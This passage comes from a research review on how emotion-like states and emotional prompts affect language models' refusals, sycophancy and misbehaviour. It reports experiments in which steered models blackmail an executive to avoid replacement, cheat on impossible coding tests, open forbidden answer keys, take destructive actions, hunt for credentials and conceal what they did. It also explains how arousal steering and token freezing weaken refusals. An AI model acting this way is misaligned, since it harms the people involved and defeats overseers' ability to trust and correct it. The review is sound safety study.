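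They also told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so they had to make some of the prompts subtler. The 16-point rise was therefore measured with carefully disguised persuasion, and a crude appeal might reduce compliance.

Although these seven principles worked on models, other findings about human compliance may not carry over. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that only some human patterns transfer to models, so researchers have to test each one separately. It notes that attacks that escalate from innocent to harmful requests succeed 84% to 94% of the time on average. Gradual escalation also works on people, but a model may just be continuing the pattern of its earlier answers.

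### Sad users and friendly models

A user's emotion can also change whether a model answers correctly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make replies from 1,617 real chatbot conversations warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

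On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the original models. This gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user admired or deferred to the model. Anger and happiness did not change it significantly.

Sadness may have a different effect from anger because warm models try to comfort people, and a sad user seems to need comfort more than an angry one does. The training data may contain many examples of people softening the truth for a struggling friend. Negative emotion in general can't explain the difference, since anger is as negative as sadness.

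The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' mistakes. In the paper's main illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the message was also emotional. This fits the earlier experiment on premature decisions, in which most models endorsed a distressed user's plan more readily than a neutral user's.

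The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so training on the conversations alone did not cause the errors. How much a user's sadness matters therefore depends partly on the character developers have trained a model to play. Findings on human mood can't predict this, because they concern the responder's own feelings, not how warmly the responder has been taught to treat others.

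The warm and original models refused AdvBench requests at similar rates. A model can therefore become more willing to tell a sad user something false without becoming more willing to help with fraud or weapons. Adding expressions of sadness to those requests would show whether warm models still refuse as often as the originals when the user sounds sad.

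## Do emotion-like states inside a model lead it to misbehave?

Emotion-like states can lead a model to misbehave when researchers amplify them. In experiments by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward "desperate" made it cheat and blackmail more often. There is less evidence that such states cause misbehaviour when nobody steers the model. Calm or cheerful states can also cause it. None of these experiments measures whether a model refuses a user's harmful request. The models blackmail, cheat or delete files without any user asking them to, which is more like human trolling than like agreeing to a request.

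### How to build an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues built their vectors from stories Claude wrote about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, Claude wrote 1,200 stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story, skipping the first 49 tokens because the emotion might not be apparent that early.

The average for the "desperate" stories also reflects what all the stories have in common, so they subtracted the average across all emotions:

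*v*(desperate) = *m*(desperate) − *m*(all emotions)

Here each *m* is an average activation. The researchers then recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions in which they varied, and removed those directions from the vectors. They measure an emotion by how far the model's current activations point along that emotion's vector.

To check whether vectors built this way respond to danger itself or only to frightening words, the researchers had a user report taking the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, a user who had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg felt great and wanted more. The model's early layers showed no clear difference between the doses,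 but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger one. The user was cheerful both times, so the vector was not just reflecting the user's mood.

This rules out the crudest surface cues, though a model could recognise an overdose without being in anything like a state of fear. Some of the other evidence is easier to explain without emotion-like states. The vectors' two main directions of variation correlate with human ratings of valence (*r* = 0.81) and arousal (*r* = 0.66). Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a similar correlation for valence (0.72) in a Gemma model that had only been pretrained. The correlation for arousal was less stable, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

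But much simpler methods also pick up emotion from text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers whatever the context. Averaging these over a story correctly identified its emotion, out of twelve, 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% by guessing, even though the writer was not allowed to name the emotion. Vectors taken from a language model did better, but being able to read emotions from a model's activations doesn't show that they affect what it does, so we also need the steering experiments.

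### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does this.

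The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering with this vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. Steering toward "calm" lowered it. The odds ratio for steering with "desperate" is about 9, compared with 1.67 for the effect of stress stories on harmful compliance. This comparison is weak evidence about prompts, because researchers can make a steered vector much stronger than a story would.

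Anthropic found a similar pattern in coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution proved too slow, the model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Jhaveri and colleagues report that steering toward "desperate" raised cheating from 5% to 70%, while steering toward "calm" reduced it.

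How upset the model sounded was a poor guide to whether it would cheat. When the researchers steered it away from "calm", it cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they steered it toward "desperate", it cheated just as much, but its reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, so someone looking for distress in its text would have missed those cases.

Two results from the blackmail test don't fit the idea that negative emotion simply makes a model behave worse. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but with strong "anger" the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. The blackmail rate can therefore fall without the model behaving any better. Reducing "nervous", an unpleasant emotion, also increased blackmail. This is a little like the human finding that frightened people take fewer risks, though the blackmail test did not measure risk-taking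 directly.

### Steering other models

Independent tests have had mixed results. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a test of a similar blackmail scenario on Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model. The author built a single "desperate versus calm" vector from 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation with different emotions. The author also recorded whether the replies still made sense, since blackmail could become less frequent simply because the replies were incoherent.

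| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Random vectors, double strength | 0% | 0% |

The experiment is decent evidence that calm steering reduces blackmail in this scenario, but not that desperation steering increases it. Judging by the percentages, each condition probably had 15 runs, which would mean 2 cases of blackmail with calm steering and 10 without steering (p ≈ 0.008). Desperation steering added only two more cases, which could easily be chance. The author is about 80% confident that the steering effect is real but only about 50% confident that emotion is the right explanation, partly because the experiment didn't test a random vector at the lower strength for comparison.

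*Emotion steering moves cheat* tested the even smaller Gemma-2-2B and found a less consistent effect of calm. According to the prompt, the model had failed a coding test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. Steering toward "calm" and "confident" together raised the rate at which it faked a pass from 26% to 44%. When the model could instead cheat by copying a stored answer, the same steering lowered cheating from 46% to 8%. "Calm" alone did not increase cheating on either task, so confidence may have caused the rise on the first. The absolute rates are uncertain because two AI judges agreed only moderately about which replies were cheating.

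Jhaveri and colleagues got a null result with Gemma 3 27B. Steering toward desperation lowered the model's rate of rule-breaking by 4.0 percentage points, and a random vector of the same size lowered it by 4.2. They used gentle steering, so stronger steering might still have had an effect.

*Under Pressure* found that steering toward pressure had opposite effects on two Qwen models of different sizes. The researcher built a steering vector from the difference between replies to a pressuring message and replies to a calm one, then asked the models to choose between an honest option and a shortcut. Steering toward pressure raised the larger model's probability of choosing the shortcut from 52% to 59%, and steering toward calm lowered it to 45%. In the smaller model, pressure lowered the probability from 16% to 12%, and calm raised it to 27%. The test had only four questions, too few to show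 whether size explains the difference.

### When positive emotions do harm

Calm steering made blackmail rarer, but it may make other misbehaviour more common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Sonnet 4.5, examines coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut off each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there.

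Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects. Without steering, vectors for pleasant emotions were also more active, and those for unpleasant emotions less active, before a destructive action than at similar points where the model deliberated instead.

These results make more sense if different kinds of misbehaviour have different causes. Blackmail takes planning, and in these scenarios the model has a threat to escape. Deleting the wrong files more often happens because the model fails to stop and check. Anthropic suggests a parallel with people who ruminate when they feel bad, and Forgas's work on people also links bad moods to more careful thinking. On this view, the effect of a negative emotion depends on whether a model that thinks carefully would find a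 reason to stop or a way to cheat.

Pleasant emotions can also make a model too agreeable. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*, activating "happy", "loving" and "calm" in Claude led to sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user who is wrong. Steering also changed what Sonnet 4.5 preferred to do. The researchers scored 64 activities, from formatting data to defrauding elderly people, by how often the model chose each over the others, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Without steering, formatting data scored 1,374 and defrauding elderly people scored 583. Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

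Some negative emotion may accompany resistance to harm. In one case, a user asked Claude for help getting young, lower-income people with "high-spending behavior" to use a product more. The "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning as it recognised that the request was harmful. This case did not involve steering, so the vector's activity may have reflected that recognition without making the model more likely to resist.

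A steering result from Mythos Preview is more suggestive. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. When researchers amplified an internal feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model declined to continue more often. The ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature were all unpleasant and high in arousal, and the closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity was small (a cosine of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction), so this is only weak evidence that something like anger helps a model refrain from misbehaving.

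### Emotions or situations?

An emotion vector might affect behaviour because it is tied to a kind of situation. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that models may organise what they process around features of a situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories would also capture these features. The "desperate" vector would then partly mean "no acceptable options left", and a model steered with it would do what agents in that position tend to do in its training text.

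Peiris's theory fits what happened when Mythos Preview attempted an impossible proof. The "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck, fell when the model settled on proving a trivial case, and spiked again when the model briefly doubted that this would work. By the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" were rising as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds it odd that positive emotion followed a failure, but people also feel relieved when they wrongly think they have solved a problem, so this example doesn't distinguish the two theories.

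Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate. That doesn't follow either, because a desperate person can plan quietly. The stronger argument is that steering toward "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect on destructive actions as steering toward paranoia, an unpleasant emotion. This is hard to explain by valence, but easy to explain if both push the model toward situations in which people take care.

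Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview covered up what it had done. Anthropic analysed those episodes with other tools and found features for concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors did not change during a cover-up, monitoring them for desperation would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

### Moods that follow the text

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vectors as "local", meaning that they reflect the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming text, so they don't behave much like a lingering mood. During a story, they track the character, and when the story ends they return to tracking Claude. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active while the model processed a frantic email from the executive, and only later when the model reasoned about its own position.

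The researchers also compared vector readings at the end of a user's message with those just before Claude's reply, using messages to which Claude would probably respond with a different emotion from the user's. The two were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the emotion in the reply (*r* = 0.87), so they seem to be part of how Claude prepares what to write.

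Emotional context can carry over within a conversation. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The model's later layers still represented the two versions differently during the description of the party. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a persistent emotional state of Claude's own, though they point out that the model could track one by looking back at earlier text.

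A person can stay in a bad mood without rereading the insult that caused it. Human emotions also affect more than what a person says. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that they reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and that Claude's vectors change its output without doing this. Despite this difference, a brief spike in the "desperate" vector at the moment of choice could be enough to tip a model toward blackmail.

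### Repeated failure

Repeated failure is the closest match between the human and model experiments. In the trolling study by Cheng and colleagues, people did badly on a hard quiz and then had a chance to misbehave. Researchers can do something similar to a model by repeatedly rejecting its answers, without using a frightening story or steering.

Some models respond with what looks like extreme distress when their answers are repeatedly rejected. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer in neutral language. A second model rated the frustration in the replies from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B's average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and over 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a high level. Gemini models also showed apparent distress, but fewer than 1% of conversations with the other models,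 including Claude, GPT and Grok, reached a high level.

These differences came mainly from post-training. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models expressed similar amounts of distress before post-training, which increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on only 280 pairs of distressed and calm replies, and the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. A human tendency to be upset by failure would be much harder to remove and wouldn't vary so sharply with who had trained the person.

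Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether rejection also makes Gemma 3 27B break rules. The model received up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies. It could then misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false claim or quitting. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies.

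By coincidence, this effect is about the same size as the hard quiz's effect on trolling, with an odds ratio of about 1.9 in both experiments and increases of 16 and 14 percentage points. But the quiz had nothing to do with the political discussion that followed, and trolling strangers couldn't improve anyone's score. Almost all of Gemma's extra misbehaviour came from opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often. A model that has just failed seven times has a practical reason to look at the answers. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would therefore read the file.

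The failure was therefore relevant to Gemma's decision, whereas the quiz was an incidental source of bad feeling. Jhaveri and colleagues also had the model correct arithmetic errors, a less closely related task, and rejection did not make it any worse. To match the human experiment, researchers would have to reject a model's puzzle answers and then see how it treats someone else in an unrelated conversation.

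There is some evidence that Gemma's internal state mattered as well as the practical reason. After accounting for the number of rejections, a one-standard-deviation rise in the model's internal frustration reading was associated with about 30% higher odds of misbehaviour. The desperation reading predicted misbehaviour equally well, but the frustration a judge saw in the text did not. However, these readings could reflect how stuck the model was, as Peiris's theory would suggest, and steering the model towards desperation did not reproduce the effect.

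The frustration also disappeared quickly. The judge's rating fell to near zero when the next message was neutral, whereas people's anger usually takes minutes to fade, even without brooding. However, the model still reported more negative feeling on a questionnaire. Jhaveri and colleagues interpret the disagreement between their measures as a sign of several related states rather than one general mood.

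### Pressure in the prompt

If feeling stressed were enough to make a model cheat, a stressful message should make it cheat even without mentioning a shortcut. *Under Pressure* tested the smaller Qwen model on four impossible coding tasks. After the model's first attempt, the researcher sent it one of eight follow-up messages, then searched its final reply for words that suggested a shortcut and words that admitted the task was impossible. The researcher ran each message 20 times.

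| Message | What it told the model | Shortcut words | Honest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Give the most truthful answer | 0 | 7 |
| Curiosity | Explain why the task is impossible | 0 | 6 |
| Encouragement | Honesty is the right move | 0 | 4 |
| Shame | You failed where others succeeded | 0 | 2 |
| Approval | Senior managers are watching | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | The project may be cut, and only the visible tests count | 2 | 2 |
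| Urgency | The system is down, so make it work on the visible inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Pressure | A narrow shortcut is acceptable | 11 | 0 |

Shortcut words appeared only after messages that told the model to focus on the visible tests or inputs. The shame message, which was closest to the hard quiz, produced none. The word search also exaggerates the effect of the pressure message. It counted "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut" as shortcut words, and both phrases appear in that message, so a model that only repeated the message would have looked as if it were cheating.

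A more reliable sign of cheating is code that passes all the visible tests but fails some hidden ones. This happened in three runs after the pressure message, one after the approval message and none after the others. The size of the change in the model's activations was also a poor guide to its behavior. The urgency message changed them most and the pressure message least, but the pressure message produced by far the most shortcut words.

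Threats alone also seem to have less effect than expected in other models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play Wordle and two other puzzle games with built-in ways to cheat. Some prompts only told the model to win, while stress prompts promised rewards and punishments or warned that another system would replace the model if it lost. The researchers describe both the stress prompts and separate prompts to obey the rules as less effective than expected. Even a large effect would have been hard to attribute to emotion, because a model threatened with replacement might also cheat to avoid being replaced.

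## Does emotion change refusals through a lasting state or through word choice?

Emotion probably changes refusals partly through word choice, while the evidence for a lasting state is weak. When researchers steer a model toward higher arousal, it refuses fewer harmful requests and is less likely to start a reply with words such as "I can't". But nobody has shown that emotion works only through those words, and several results are hard to explain by word choice alone.

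### Rival explanations

A distressing context might make a model more inclined to help. Developers train models both to help and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims conflict when a request is doubtful. If distress favors helping, a model should answer more requests of every kind, especially when the user is the one who is upset. But in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered fewer harmless requests, and in the stress-story experiment, nobody in the conversation needed help.

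Refusals may also weaken because safety training used mostly neutral text, as Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest. If so, adding emotional examples to the training should fix the problem, and relaxation texts should weaken refusals as much as frightening ones do. A system prompt about a tropical beach is probably about as unusual as one about a hurricane, yet the beach prompt hardly changed compliance.

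The model may instead continue in a character that the text suggests. Anthropic compares a model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters. Its researchers found that Claude represents a speaker's emotion in much the same way whether the speaker is the assistant, the user or a person in a story. A first-person account of an ambush could therefore turn the assistant into something like a frightened soldier. If so, the same story should affect refusals less in the third person, and changing the narrator should affect them as much as changing the emotion. Nobody seems to have tested this with the frightening stories.

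Finally, emotion may only change how likely a model is to use the words that begin a refusal, which Sun and colleagues call lexical mediation. In that case, the effect should disappear when researchers hold those words fixed, and it shouldn't appear in tasks that don't involve them. None of these explanations requires a mood, which would have to persist and affect unrelated tasks.

### Finding valence and arousal inside a model

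Sun and colleagues started with 211,225 texts, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral, and kept those with a single label. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of each text with that label, then subtracted the average for the neutral texts.

They also asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal from −1 to +1. It rated fear at −0.70 for valence and 0.80 for arousal, and sadness at −0.80 and −0.60. Next, they found the main directions in which the 27 vectors differ (*u*₁, *u*₂ and so on) and used regression to find the mixture that best matched the ratings:

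valence axis = *b*₁*u*₁ + *b*₂*u*₂ + …

The weights *b* come from the regression. The arousal axis was built the same way, then adjusted to be perpendicular to the valence axis.

The emotions' positions on the axes correlated with the model's ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but those ratings had been used to build the axes. In a more independent test, on 44,728 words that people had rated, the correlations were 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's ratings. Sun and colleagues point out that how arousing a word is depends on context, which an isolated word lacks.

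The choice of emotions may be another problem. The model rated only two of the 27, sadness and disappointment, as having negative arousal, and the calmest pleasant emotion, relief, scored 0. The low end of the axis could therefore represent something closer to dejection than calm. Using human ratings instead produced a similar but not identical arousal axis (cosine above 0.65).

Steering toward high arousal made the model's replies to neutral prompts 0.50 points more aroused in tone on a scale from 1 to 5, while steering toward low arousal made them 0.16 points less aroused. Steering toward pleasantness raised arousal by 0.49 points, almost as much as steering toward high arousal, but did not reduce refusals as reliably. This suggests that excited writing isn't what reduces refusals.

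### How much steering changed refusals

To test refusals, Sun and colleagues added the arousal vector at every layer and every token, and a second model labelled the replies. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from HarmBench:

| Arousal steering | Requests refused | Chance that the reply opens with a refusal word |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| −0.10 | 90.0% | 92.5% |
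| None | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| +0.10 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 65.4% |

Steering at +0.30 cut refusals from 86.5% to 59.5%, which multiplied the odds of not refusing by about 4.4. Steering at +0.10 multiplied those odds by about 1.4.

At +0.45, refusals fell to about 5%, but between 29% and 71% of replies were incoherent when arousal steering was this strong, compared with under 2% at strengths up to 0.20. The paper doesn't give the share at 0.30, so incoherent replies may explain some of the fall to 59.5% too. These replies aren't refusals, but they don't help anyone commit a crime either, so these figures don't measure the harmful compliance rate.

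Steering toward low arousal also made the model refuse harmless requests. At a steering strength of −0.45, it refused 86% of the harmless requests in two benchmarks, OKTest and XSTest, up from 20% and 8%. At least 29% of replies were broken at that strength, so either the researchers left those replies out or the judge counted some of them as refusals.

Qwen3-14B provides cleaner evidence. It needed about seven times stronger steering, but its refusals fell from 89.5% to 67.0% with only 0.5% of replies broken. Steering the other way raised refusals to 95.5%. Qwen3-8B's refusals also fell to 67.0%, but 17% of its replies were broken. In Llama, random vectors changed the refusal rate by no more than two or three points. The arousal axis therefore seems to affect refusals, though it's less clear what the axis represents.

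Valence had a less consistent effect. Steering Llama toward unpleasantness at a strength of 0.30 raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 8% to 55%, and steering toward pleasantness lowered them to 2%. The pattern was weaker on the other benchmarks.

A separate team also found that low valence and low arousal made a model safer. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). On HarmBench, moderately negative valence lowered the probability of an unsafe output by 52.7% relative to neutral steering, and moderately low arousal lowered it by 21.7%. High dominance lowered it by 68.3%, but it also made the model fall back on generic statements that it could not answer.

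This is only partial support, because the measure of unsafe output included biased and made-up answers as well as harmful ones. They also compared their method with randomly chosen features only on logic puzzles, so random changes to the model might have had some of the same effect on safety.

### Why the first words matter

Sun and colleagues found that 77.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals opened with "I can't", while none of its helpful replies did. Helpful replies were more likely to start with "Here" (19.1%) or "Yes" (8.2%). The researchers identified 21 tokens like these, some typical of refusals and others of compliance.

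At every steering strength in the table, the chance that the first word is a refusal word is within six percentage points of the refusal rate. This fits the word-choice explanation, but it would also happen if emotion changed the model's judgement of the request, because a model that is about to refuse for any reason is likely to start with "I can't".

The opening words of a reply strongly affect whether a model refuses, even without emotion in the prompt. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), most safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply and leaves later ones less protected. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B refused more harmful tasks when it was made to begin its replies with "I can't", but it also refused many harmless ones.

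Emotion could affect these words through the way a model picks its next token. The model scores each token by how closely the token's stored vector matches the model's final activations. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors for refusal words point slightly toward unpleasantness and low arousal, while those for compliance words point toward pleasantness. Steering toward pleasantness or arousal should therefore raise the score of "Here" relative to "I can't".

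However, the average positions of the two groups differ by 0.023 in valence and only about 0.007 in arousal. On those figures, valence steering should have the clearer effect on refusals, but arousal steering did. (The paper also gives an angle between the groups that would make arousal the larger difference, so one of the figures may be wrong.)

### What freezing 21 words shows

Sun and colleagues tested whether the 21 telltale tokens cause refusals by freezing the tokens' scores. They recorded how highly the model scored each token as the first word of its reply, then held those scores fixed at every later step. Without any steering, this lowered refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing 21 random tokens made no difference.

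Freezing did not change the first word, so the change in refusals must have come from later words. "Can't" is an unlikely first word, so its score started low, and keeping it low presumably stopped the model from continuing "I" with "can't". The model usually did not find another way to refuse, as a person who couldn't say "can't" would.

This is fairly good evidence that Llama's refusals depend on a small set of words. It would be stronger if the researchers had reported how many of the altered replies made sense. "I" scores very highly as a first word, so freezing its score could scatter "I"s through the reply. The random tokens are also a weak control, since most would score poorly at every step anyway. Freezing 21 common words would be a fairer comparison.

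The test doesn't show that emotion affects refusals only through these words. A model has to put every refusal into words, so blocking the words will reduce refusals whatever caused them. Sun and colleagues say that other mechanisms may also be involved.

They also froze the words while steering toward low arousal:

| | No steering | Steering toward low arousal (−0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Words free to change | 86.5% refused | 90.0% refused |
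| Words frozen | 26.0% refused | 44.0% refused |

Steering raised refusals by 3.5 points when the words could change and by 18 points when they were frozen, so its effect did not disappear with freezing. The researchers conclude that it collapsed. They base this on the fall in refusals from 90.0% to 44.0% when the words were frozen, but the effect of steering is the difference between refusal rates with and without it.

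Steering may still have worked through the words, since it had probably changed their opening scores before the researchers froze them. Freezing the words at their scores without steering would help test this.

Arousal steering seems to differ from the usual way of making a model refuse more or less often, which is to steer along a direction found by comparing harmful and harmless requests. In Llama, that direction is almost perpendicular to both emotion axes (86.5° from the plane they form), so arousal steering is not just a weaker version of the usual method.

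### Effects that refusal words don't explain

Miao and colleagues measured both the first words of replies and how often the model refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, a distressed opening statement roughly doubled the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word at the start of the reply, but raised refusals of harmless requests by only about 3 percentage points. When the researchers steered the model's refusal-related features directly, the odds rose by a similar factor (about 2.3), but refusals rose by about 15 percentage points. Similar changes in first-word odds can evidently accompany very different changes in refusals.

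In Qwen3-8B, distress in the prompt multiplied the odds of opening with a refusal word by about 25, yet the model still answered about three quarters of the harmless requests. Sympathy is the likely reason, since condolences and refusals can both open with "I'm sorry". Reversing the change in the model's refusal-related features removed only about a third of the shift in first words (measured in log odds), which suggests that much of the shift had little to do with refusing.

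Arousal steering also affected sycophancy. Sun and colleagues gave Llama multiple-choice questions in which the user had already stated an opinion. On political questions, the model agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 84% with arousal at +0.30 and 61% at −0.30. Refusal words shouldn't matter much here, because a multiple-choice answer doesn't need to open with "Here" or "I can't". A general tendency to go along with the user would explain the effects on both refusals and sycophancy more easily than word choice would, which gives some support to the idea of a stronger pull to help.

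Emotional steering can also change a judgement when there is nothing to refuse. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, a model looked at photographs of buildings after earthquakes and labelled each one green, yellow or red. Adding a fear vector, which came from unrelated emotional scenes, raised the share of unsafe buildings it labelled red from 27.0% to 75.7%. Happiness and random vectors had no significant effect. By the published measures, the share of other buildings labelled red also rose, from none to about 36%, so the model had not become better at spotting damage.

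Almost all of this effect (94.4%) appeared when the researcher steered the model only while it examined the photographs, before it chose a label. Fear may have led the model to write more alarming descriptions, so word choice in a broader sense could still be responsible, but those words can't have been the openings of refusals. Replacing the colour labels with arbitrary letters would show whether the fear vector simply makes the word "red" more likely.

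### Looking for a state that lasts

Anthropic looked for a lasting emotional state in Claude and did not find a convincing one. Its researchers wrote dialogues in which a character openly expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated, then trained a probe to identify the emotion in all of them. With 15 emotions to choose from, the probe was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% when the character talked about something unrelated, compared with about 7% for guessing.

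On ordinary documents, however, the probe responded most strongly to passages with no obvious emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

Zhang and Zhong found that traces of a user's emotion last into the model's reply, and that anger and fear stay detectable for longer than joy or surprise. They suggest that an assistant keeps up a soothing or sympathetic tone after an angry or frightened message but acknowledges good news only briefly. The traces could therefore reflect the tone of the reply, and Zhang and Zhong did not test whether the traces affected a later decision.

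Refusals can also persist without any emotion. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, models tested on one benchmark refused 90% of the time after refusing the previous request, compared with about 33% after answering it. But the researchers had put similar requests next to each other, and similar requests tend to get similar replies. The carryover weakened when they shuffled the topics. If an upsetting conversation leads to one refusal, several more could therefore follow without a lasting mood.

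A developer can build something more like a mood by giving an agent a stored emotional variable. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent that updates such a variable after each turn, and whose emotional tone changed gradually and recovered after a hostile exchange. A version that computed its emotion from scratch each turn showed neither the gradual change nor the recovery, which suggests that the mood-like behaviour came from the stored variable.

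If a prompt created a general state, we might expect it to affect many kinds of task. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested emotional openings on six kinds of task, including mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, and usually found only small changes in accuracy. Stronger wording made little further difference. The effects varied more on social tasks, where a person's feelings are more likely to be relevant to the answer. These results are only some evidence against a general state, because sad people can often still do arithmetic well.

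### Could terror and gloom have opposite effects?

The arousal results might explain why the experiments on prompts conflict. Terror is a high-arousal emotion and gloom a low-arousal one, so if a prompt can move a model along the arousal axis, frightening stories might weaken refusals while gloomy statements strengthen them. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed.

The best support comes from Sun and colleagues, who placed 15 gloomy statements, such as "Your friend Bob is dead" and "Your career is completely ruined," before requests. All 15 moved Llama's activations toward lower valence and arousal, and the statement that shifted them most raised refusals by 30%. But in an experiment by Kuznetsov and colleagues, frightening stories slightly raised harmful compliance.

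The two results may not conflict. Llama already refused 86.5% of the HarmBench requests, so refusals of those could not have risen by 30%, and at least some of the rise must have come from harmless requests. Kuznetsov and colleagues tested only harmful ones. Emotional text might make a model worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, so that it refuses more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones.

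The gloomy statements include some that would alarm most people, such as "Your sister Alice has gone missing" and one about a family home burning down. These also lowered arousal in the model, so we can't assume that a story about an ambush would raise arousal just because it would frighten a person.

Steering with individual emotions is a more direct problem for the hypothesis. Sun and colleagues added the vectors for six emotions to Llama at a strength of 0.30, and refusals of harmful requests rose with every one:

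| Emotion added | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
| Fear | 92.5% |
| Excitement | 93.8% |
| Joy | 95.5% |
| Anger | 97.5% |
| Disgust | 98.0% |
| Sadness | 98.5% |

If terror weakened refusals, adding fear should have lowered the refusal rate, but it raised it. The differences between emotions fit the idea that arousal weakens refusals slightly better, since fear and excitement raised refusals least and sadness raised them most. The researchers made each vector by subtracting neutral text, so all six may share a general "emotional" component that raises refusals and hides a smaller, opposite effect of arousal. But anger has the second-highest arousal rating of the 27 emotions, and it raised refusals nearly as much as sadness did.

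Results for distressed users also conflict with the idea that arousal makes refusals less likely. Miao and colleagues define distress as unpleasant and activated, yet Qwen3-8B left more harmless requests unanswered when users were distressed. A model may react differently to a user's distress than to a narrator's, but then arousal alone doesn't explain the results.

No published experiment seems to have varied valence and arousal independently in prompts and then measured refusals. Ho and colleagues came closest, using happy, sad, angry and anxious scenes that models rated for valence and arousal. But they measured gambling rather than refusals, and they had no calm, pleasant scene to compare with the sad one.

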